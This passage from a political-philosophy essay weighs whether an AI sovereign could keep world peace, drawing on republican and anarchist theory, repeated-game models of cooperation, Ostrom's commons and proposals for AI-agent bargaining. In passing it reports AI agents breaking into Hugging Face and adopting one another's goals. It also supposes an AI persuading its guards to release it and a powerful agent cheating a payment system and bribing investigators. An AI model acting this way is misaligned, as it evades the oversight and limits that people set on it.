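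People might try to avoid the dilemma by letting voters block any new action by the AI but not its enforcement of existing treaties. But an AI powerful enough to enforce those treaties against the strongest states could also ignore the voters on everything else.

Rost suggests that several AIs with different goals might check one another. *The Enlightened Absolutists* describes a similar idea from the Greek historian Polybius, who thought Rome was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each block the others. But people ruled by several AIs would lack the share of power that ordinary Romans had through the assemblies, and would have to hope that the AIs kept disagreeing. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, however, adopted one another's goals. And if the AIs did disagree about whether to enforce a treaty, states could not rely on it.

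### Exchanging many masters for one

Defenders of an AI sovereign can reply that few people are free by Pettit's standard now. A nuclear-armed state can destroy a foreign city whose residents have no say over that state's leaders, which meets all three of his conditions for domination. Many people also live under governments they cannot remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that domination comes in degrees and that one person can dominate another without total power. An AI that disarmed states and restrained tyrants might therefore reduce the amount of domination in the world.

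Republicans cannot easily dismiss the argument that an AI sovereign would protect people from domination, because they defend ordinary states in a similar way. A state protects people from domination by employers, landlords and neighbours, but the power it needs to do so could let it dominate them itself. Pettit's solution is for citizens to control the state. An AI sovereign would extend the state's protection to the whole world, but the people it protected would not control it.

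Some people would gain more than others. A Norwegian can already vote her government out. Under an AI sovereign she would be safer from foreign armies but would acquire a ruler she could not dismiss. Someone who lives under a dictator already has a ruler he cannot dismiss, and would exchange him for another. If the new ruler were gentler, his life would improve, but republicans would not call him free, just as they would not call a slave free because his owner was kind. He would become freer only if the AI left his country's government to its people and they could control that government.

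Counting masters can also be misleading, because some are less constrained than others. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican theory to AI, quotes Pettit's remark that freedom requires that no doorkeeper can close a door "more or less without cost". A nuclear-armed state that attacks another usually risks retaliation, sanctions or the loss of allies, so its power over foreigners is limited. An AI with no rivals would face none of these risks. Nine states with limited power over a person might be better or worse than one ruler with unlimited power, and Pettit's conditions provide no way to compare them. The case for the AI is probably strongest for people in small countries without allies or nuclear weapons, whom a great power can already attack with little risk.

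Even people who gained protection from an AI sovereign would have reason to prefer a treaty or world federation that protected them equally well and answered to its members' voters. Republicans could therefore accept that an AI sovereign would reduce domination and still reject one, unless every arrangement under human control was likely to fail.

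## The anarchist reply and cooperation without a sovereign

Republicans object to power that people do not control, but they accept a state that its citizens control. Anarchists reject that state too. Some deny that anyone can have a right to command. Others argue that people can cooperate without a ruler, in which case nobody needs an AI sovereign to keep the peace.

### The right to command

The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin discussed something close to an AI sovereign in *God and the State*, written in 1871. He imagined a country whose laws were made by an academy of the most distinguished scientists, motivated only by love of truth. He thought the result would be monstrous. Science is always incomplete, so the academy would force people's lives to fit whatever it believed at the time. People would obey rules they did not understand because they revered the science behind them. Privilege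 would also corrupt the academy, until it worked mainly to keep people ignorant so that they would continue to need it.

An AI might escape the last of these objections if, as Goertzel thought, corruption by power is a human weakness. The other two apply to an AI at least as much as to the academy. It would know more than any scientist but not everything, and its subjects would be even less able to check its reasons. Bakunin wrote that he deferred to the bootmaker about boots, but that on important questions he consulted several experts, compared their opinions and made up his own mind. He could therefore have accepted an AI as an adviser but not as a sovereign.

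The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff gave a more general argument in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970).

1. People have a duty to be autonomous, which means deciding for themselves what they ought to do.
2. A ruler with authority has a right to be obeyed, so that people should do what it says because it says so.
3. Anyone who obeys for that reason has let somebody else decide.
4. An autonomous person therefore cannot accept any ruler's authority.

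Wolff's argument allows people to follow orders when their own judgement supports doing so. On a sinking ship, he might do what the captain says about the lifeboats because people would die in the confusion otherwise, but the captain's rank would give him no further reason. Someone who agreed with Wolff could likewise follow every order of a wise AI, if they judged that they should. His argument therefore shows only that the AI's commands would create no duty to obey, not that it would govern badly.

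The philosopher Joseph Raz replied to this kind of argument that authority is legitimate when people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying than by judging for themselves. A superhuman AI might pass this test more often than any government has. Raz made an exception for decisions that people should make for themselves even if they make them badly, such as whom to marry.

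Hobbes would have replied to Wolff that if everyone obeys only the orders they agree with, two neighbours who each think the other should disarm first will both stay armed.

### Control as a trap

In *No, no, no. What if we’re not doomed that way?*, Gillis (2019) applies anarchism to AI in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. His main complaint is that Bostrom asks how to control a superintelligence when he should ask how to resist one. Gillis thinks that any means of enslaving an AI can also be used to enslave people. For example, a government that fears its AI will talk the guards into releasing it might alter the guards' minds so that they could never change their opinions. This would keep the AI captive by taking away the guards' freedom.

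Gillis also doubts that a ruling AI could do what its supporters expect. He thinks human brains are too complex for even a "superintelligent Stalin" to work out how to satisfy billions of people, and that it would have similar trouble predicting a rebellion. This objection counts against Alexander's Gardener, which would have to optimise for everything people value. It matters less for an AI that only prevents war. The herders' enforcer, for example, could succeed without knowing what made them happy.

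Gillis wants what he calls tripwires instead of control. People would share their discoveries, severely punish anything that looked like a route to unchallenged power, and be "so unruly and dangerous in aggregate" that an AI would lose too much by fighting them. This could work even against an AI much stronger than humanity, because the stronger party may still avoid a fight in which it would lose more than it gained.

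The plan needs enforcement, however, and Gillis does not explain who would provide it. Confronting a dangerous AI project would be risky, and each party would prefer that another did it, so enforcing the tripwires is itself a collective-action problem. He says the rest of the world would use nuclear weapons against an aspiring ruler that let its plans leak. But he also says his approach ultimately requires a world with nothing like governments, which leaves it unclear who would maintain those weapons.

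### Cooperation through repeated play

The political scientist Michael Taylor made a more rigorous case against the sovereign in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987). He attacked the view that rational people will not provide themselves with peace and other shared benefits without a state. He argued that this view relies too heavily on games that people play once, whereas neighbours usually meet again.

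In the herder game, each herder makes 10 units if both hold back, 0 if both overgraze, and 11 or −1 if only one overgrazes. Now suppose they play every year, and each holds back until the other overgrazes, after which he overgrazes for ever. Let d be the weight a herder gives to next year's profit compared with this year's. If he holds back, he can expect 10 + 10d + 10d² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − d). If he overgrazes, he gets 11 this year and nothing afterwards. Holding back is at least as good when

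10/(1 − d) ≥ 11, which means d ≥ 1/11.

A herder who values next year's profit even a tenth as much as this year's will therefore hold back without an enforcer.

Permanent retaliation is harsher than necessary. Taylor analysed a milder strategy, often called tit-for-tat, in which each player starts by cooperating and then copies what the other did last time. A herder facing this strategy could also cheat by overgrazing one year and making amends the next, earning 11 and −1 in turn. This also gains him nothing if d is at least 1/11. Taylor proved that if neither constant cheating nor this alternation does better than cooperating against tit-for-tat, no other strategy does.

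The result depends on nobody knowing when the game will end. If both herders know that they will leave the meadow after ten years, neither can retaliate after the tenth, so both overgraze that year. They therefore have nothing to lose by overgrazing in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain ending does less damage to cooperation, but it still reduces d. If a herder thinks there is a 95% chance that his neighbour will sell up before next year, d is at most 0.05 and he overgrazes now.

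Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one herder overgrazes every year whatever happens, the other does best by overgrazing too. The table shows a herder's total earnings when d is 0.5.

| | Neighbour plays tit-for-tat | Neighbour always overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| Herder plays tit-for-tat | 20 | −1 |
| Herder always overgrazes | 11 | 0 |

The game is now a stag hunt, which Taylor calls an assurance game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, tit-for-tat is the better choice if a herder thinks there is more than a 10% chance that his neighbour plays it too. Moehler (2009) argues in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* that Hobbes's own problem has this structure. If that is right, people in the state of nature may need a trustworthy adviser more than a sovereign.

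Hobbes partly anticipated the argument when he warned the promise-breaking "fool" that he would lose his allies, which is a form of retaliation. But this retaliation doesn't hurt a fool who is never found out or who has become too strong to need allies.

### Where retaliation fails

Suppose a herder notices his neighbour's overgrazing only with probability q each year, perhaps because he blames his losses on the weather. A cheat can then expect several good years before retaliation begins. The smallest weight on next year's profit that deters overgrazing rises to 1/(1 + 10q).

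| Chance of noticing | Weight needed on next year's profit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |

False alarms are a separate problem. If there is a 5% chance each year that a herder wrongly believes his neighbour has cheated, permanent retaliation ends their cooperation after 20 years on average. Milder retaliation lets them resume cooperating. An AI that reported accurately on both herders would help with both problems without having to punish anybody.

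Large groups are a harder problem. David Hume observed that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the others. Taylor, who quotes him, thinks the most serious effect of group size is that it makes conditional cooperation more difficult. Suppose herders share a pasture, each limits grazing only as long as everyone else does, and each has a 1% chance a year of overgrazing by mistake. Two herders have a 98% chance of getting through a year without a mistake. The chance falls to 37% for a hundred herders and almost zero for a thousand.

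The group could tolerate a few cheats, but if a hundred herders will put up with ten, each would like to be one of the ten. Taylor shows that a large repeated dilemma can turn into a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Some cooperation is likely in such a game, but the players may fight over who has to cooperate.

The most serious failure for the argument about war occurs when a single betrayal can end the game. Suppose a herder can try to drive his neighbour away for good and take the whole meadow, worth 20 units a year. If he fails, he gets nothing from then on. He does better by attacking whenever his chance of success is above one half, however much he cares about the future, because the gains from a successful attack last as long as peace would. Concern for the future deters betrayal only if the victim survives to retaliate.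 Fearon's gunslingers, who can shoot each other in the back, have the same problem.

Hobbes's fool also asks why he should not seize a kingdom by rebellion if he can. Hobbes answered that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that a rebel who does succeed teaches others to overthrow him the same way. The second reason would not deter someone who expected to take control of the world with an AI that nobody could overthrow.

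States can avoid this trap as long as none of them can destroy another's ability to strike back. Submarines with nuclear missiles have made retaliation possible even after a surprise attack, so nuclear rivals can play something like the herders' repeated game. But their peace depends on nobody learning to locate the submarines, and a single accident could do more harm than a lifetime of overgrazing does to the herders.

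### Whether states weaken cooperation

Taylor also claims that states help to create the problems they are supposed to solve. He begins his final chapter with the anarchist Peter Kropotkin's complaint that people try to avoid a possible evil by means that are themselves a greater evil.

His least controversial example is the security dilemma. When a society forms a state to protect itself, its neighbours form or strengthen states too. This is a fair criticism of Hobbes, but it doesn't apply to a world sovereign, which would have no neighbours to threaten, and if anything it strengthens the case for one.

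Taylor thinks states also break up the small communities in which people can watch and retaliate against one another. Hume believed that small societies could live without government, and concluded that large ones need it. Taylor points out that people might instead divide large societies into smaller ones, though he accepts that neither conclusion follows from Hume's premises. A world of small communities would still need peace between them, and any community that stayed large would have an advantage in war.

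Taylor's most ambitious claim is that living under a state changes what people want and makes them less willing to cooperate without being forced. If so, nobody can justify the state by pointing to how badly people would behave without it, because the state may have made them that way. He admits that he argues for this "rather inconclusively". A well-known experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), gives him some support. When day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and the number did not fall back when the fines ended. The parents seem to have started treating lateness as something they could buy.

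The fines were small, though, and a heavier penalty would probably have worked. In the two-community experiment described earlier, the option to punish greatly increased contributions. Punishment can evidently replace goodwill as well as support it. An AI sovereign that punished reliably might not need people's goodwill while it ruled, but people would be worse off without that goodwill if the AI ever stopped working.

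Taylor has a further objection that does not depend on psychology. Even if Hobbes and Hume are right about how people behave, he says, their arguments prove only that some form of coercion is necessary, not that a government must provide it. A village can also coerce a thief, for example by refusing to trade with him.

### Ostrom's commons

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* contains the best-known evidence that communities can provide such coercion themselves. In Törbel, a Swiss village, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. Villagers can easily check this because everyone knows roughly how much hay a neighbour has. A local official fines those who send too many and keeps half the money.

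The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, fought over the best places to fish. After about ten years of trial and error, they agreed to list the sites and draw lots for them each September. Every boat then moves on to the next site each day, so that all of them get a turn at the best ones. The system hardly needs inspectors, because a fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there at dawn and will notice if somebody else has taken it.

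These cases show that people can solve collective-action problems without a distant ruler, but their solutions relied on enforcement as much as Hobbes's did. Fishers at Port Lameron in Canada, another of Ostrom's cases, defended their waters against outsiders. She also described failures, including one around Bodrum, on the Turkish coast, where fishers could not agree on limits as newcomers and larger boats arrived.

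Ostrom compared successes with failures and identified eight principles that lasting arrangements tend to share. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found the principles well supported. The table applies them to rival states.

| Ostrom's principle | Among states |
|---|---|
| The resource and its users have clear boundaries | States are easy to list, but nobody can fence off the atmosphere |
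| Rules fit local conditions | One global rule has to cover very different countries |
| Most users can help to change the rules | Treaties allow this, but a state can refuse to sign |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Satellites can spot missile silos more easily than secret laboratories |
| Penalties start small and increase | This is too late if the first offence is a nuclear attack |
| Users can settle disputes cheaply | International courts exist, but powerful states can ignore them |
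| Outside authorities let users organise | States have no authority above them to interfere |
| Large systems have smaller bodies nested inside larger ones | Alliances and regional bodies exist, but no outermost body can overrule a great power |

The principles do apply to some global problems. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have phased out almost all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world ruler forcing them to. The treaty restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, which gives them a reason to join. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. The violation was slow, detectable in the air and reversible, so other countries had time to respond.

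Substitutes for these chemicals were also fairly cheap. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions costs more, and a state that gives up a decisive lead in weapons may lose its independence. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom and several colleagues described another limit. Villages can learn from one another's failures, but people have only one globe to experiment with.

A Hobbesian can add that most of Ostrom's villages lay inside states, which kept out armies and sometimes enforced local decisions in court. The villagers still achieved real cooperation, since they wrote the rules and did the daily monitoring. Her cases are therefore better evidence for limiting what a sovereign does than for having none.

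### Bargaining through AI agents

AI could let strangers bargain as easily as villagers do. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours could reach an efficient deal without a regulator. In practice, they have to find one another, negotiate and make sure everyone pays, and these transaction costs often exceed what the deal is worth. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) proposes that everyone have an AI agent to do this work. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity.

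In one of his examples, a child has asthma, so the family's agent announces a high price for driving a diesel lorry down their street. The lorry's agent instantly compares this fee with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach a hospital, the other agents clear the road for her at no charge. Ten thousand residents could also instantly form a coalition and name a joint price for a factory's extra pollution. Similarly, *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs in digital markets, and the research organisation Forethought thinks near-term AI could help groups find deals and hold one another to account.

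Easier bargaining does not remove every obstacle. Suppose a developer would pay up to 150 to build on a street with ten houses, and needs every owner's consent. Nine owners would accept 10 each and the tenth would accept 12. Krier suggests that they submit their lowest prices in private and all receive the same amount, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. But if everyone must agree, the common price has to satisfy the most demanding owner. The tenth can claim that he needs 14, and the developer will still pay, because the total is only 140. If he claims 16, the total exceeds 150 and the deal collapses. Faster agents would not solve this problem, because only each owner knows his own lowest price.

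Krier proposes to discourage extreme demands by taxing owners in proportion to the price they name, which would make exaggeration expensive. That could work, but it is not a voluntary bargain, because somebody has to collect the tax from owners who never agreed to it.

Somebody must also decide who pays whom. If residents have a right to clean air, the factory must buy their consent, and if the factory has a right to pollute, they must pay it to stop. Krier accepts that assigning these rights is a political choice, and that it affects the outcome as well as who ends up with the money. A poor farmer may sell his right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash, not because he minds the smoke less. The three countries that share a river would also have to settle who holds which rights before their agents could trade.

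Krier is not an anarchist, and he accepts most of what Hobbes would demand. He leaves contracts, basic rights and protection from violence to a leaner state. If a haulage company refuses to pay the fee its agent agreed to, a court must make it pay. Bargaining would not stop someone who plans to release a plague, since he is "not a market participant to be bargained with". Krier also recognises that nobody can enforce a contract against the sovereign, and hopes that transparency and automatic audits would deter a government from breaking its word.

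The Cosmos Institute, whose blog carried the essay, also published a reader's comment that a more powerful agent might cheat the payment system and then bribe whoever investigates. This worry is hard to dismiss after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The system therefore needs an enforcer that can defeat the strongest agent in it, and that enforcer might have to be an AI too.

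### Deals between rival states

Some writers on AI think bargaining between AIs could end great-power rivalry. Two rivals that cannot trust each other's promises might have their AIs design a settlement, jointly train a new AI to enforce it, and give that AI control of their weapons. Each side could inspect the new AI, but neither could change it alone.

The inspection would not need to be perfect, and the two sides could accept a less trustworthy machine if the war they would otherwise fight were worse. In the ten-year dispute described earlier, war was worth 4.5 to the declining state and a guaranteed equal split was worth 5. Suppose the enforcer might be secretly loyal to the other side and leave the declining state with nothing. That state should accept the enforcer only if the chance of this is below 10%. If the war would be nuclear and therefore worth only 1, it should accept even a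 79% chance of betrayal.

Such a settlement is an alternative to a world sovereign at first, but it would create one, because once the great powers had handed over their weapons, the new AI would hold decisive force over everyone else as well. The terms would reflect the balance of power when they signed. If each government's AI served its leaders and not its people, those leaders could permanently divide the world between themselves. One side could also attack while the AIs were still negotiating.

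### Defence instead of enforcement

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make attacks harder so that people need an enforcer less. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called this "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised or democratic. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect without giving anyone power over others, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking claims online. He suggested that Switzerland's mountains helped its people govern themselves by making the country hard to conquer.

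This proposal addresses a basic premise of Hobbes's argument, that even the weakest person can kill the strongest. If good defences made that impossible, people would have less reason to strike first, and the case for a sovereign would be weaker even if no one became kinder or more trusting.

Defences might not work against the most destructive weapons. If each of the 8,000 people implied by Bostrom's estimate tried once to destroy civilisation, defences that stopped 999 attempts in 1,000 would still let eight through. Defences that limit the damage, such as air filters that slow every epidemic, are therefore as important as those that prevent attacks. It is also hard to predict which inventions will favour defence. For example, software that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first. Strong defences also protect rulers who torture their own people, as Yudkowsky argued about his polises.

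In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin went beyond defence and suggested that, if stronger measures became necessary, governments could make large AI chips stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. The approval would cover either all the chips or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company. People would still control this mechanism, but it would be a central enforcement power over large-scale AI computing.

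### Two critics of Alexander

Two well-known critics of Alexander's case for a Gardener doubt that competition is as destructive as he fears, though neither argues for anarchism. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* claims that his traps depend on people being completely selfish, and that many would disappear if people were only 95% selfish.

The herder game allows a rough test of this. If a herder counts his neighbour's profit at 5% of his own, holding back is worth 10.5 to him and overgrazing 10.95, so he still overgrazes. To hold back in a single season, he would have to count it at just over 9%. But if the game is repeated, 5% is enough as long as he gives next year about 4% as much weight as this year, instead of the 9% he would need if he ignored his neighbour's profit.

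A little kindness does much less in a large group. In one of Alexander's examples, 1,000 fish farms share a lake, and each farm that pollutes costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs its owner $300 a month and saves the other farmers $999 in total. A farmer who values their money at 5% of his own gains the equivalent of about $51 a month by fitting one, so he would need to value their money six times as much, at about 30% of his own, for the filter to be worth buying.

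*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* has a better solution for the lake. The farmers sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign, so nobody risks paying for a filter while the rest pollute. A court then fines anyone who breaks it. The post openly relies on a court, since its aim is to defend markets with a small state. Hobbes could have accepted the whole scheme, because he claimed only that somebody must enforce agreements. States that share an atmosphere have no court to enforce such a contract.

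The economist Robin Hanson argues that organisations and whole civilisations tend to decay, and that competition at the largest scale is the only remedy that has worked reliably so far. He notes that life on Earth has competed for four billion years without destroying everything of value. He accepts that competition will make his descendants' values drift, but thinks this is much less dangerous than an AI that conquers the world and then decays, or that prevents people from settling distant planets.

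Hanson identifies a weakness in the case for an AI sovereign. A ruler without rivals may never discover its own mistakes, because it can't see anyone else doing better. Letting cities or companies compete under it would help correct their failings but not the ruler's. A Hobbesian can reply that competition between firms is useful largely because the law stops them from burning down one another's factories. Competition between states has no such limit. It corrects decay partly through conquest, and a war of conquest fought with nuclear weapons could destroy the societies that competition is supposed to improve. Humanity's long record of surviving this competition is also less reassuring than it looks, since nobody would be here to observe the record if competition had ended in extinction.

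For most problems, Hanson recommends trying promising ideas on a small scale and copying those that work. People could test Krier's agents in one neighbourhood or Buterin's air filters in one school. They can't test a ruler with no rivals this way, because a town governed by an AI would still have neighbours, and a national government that could switch the AI off.
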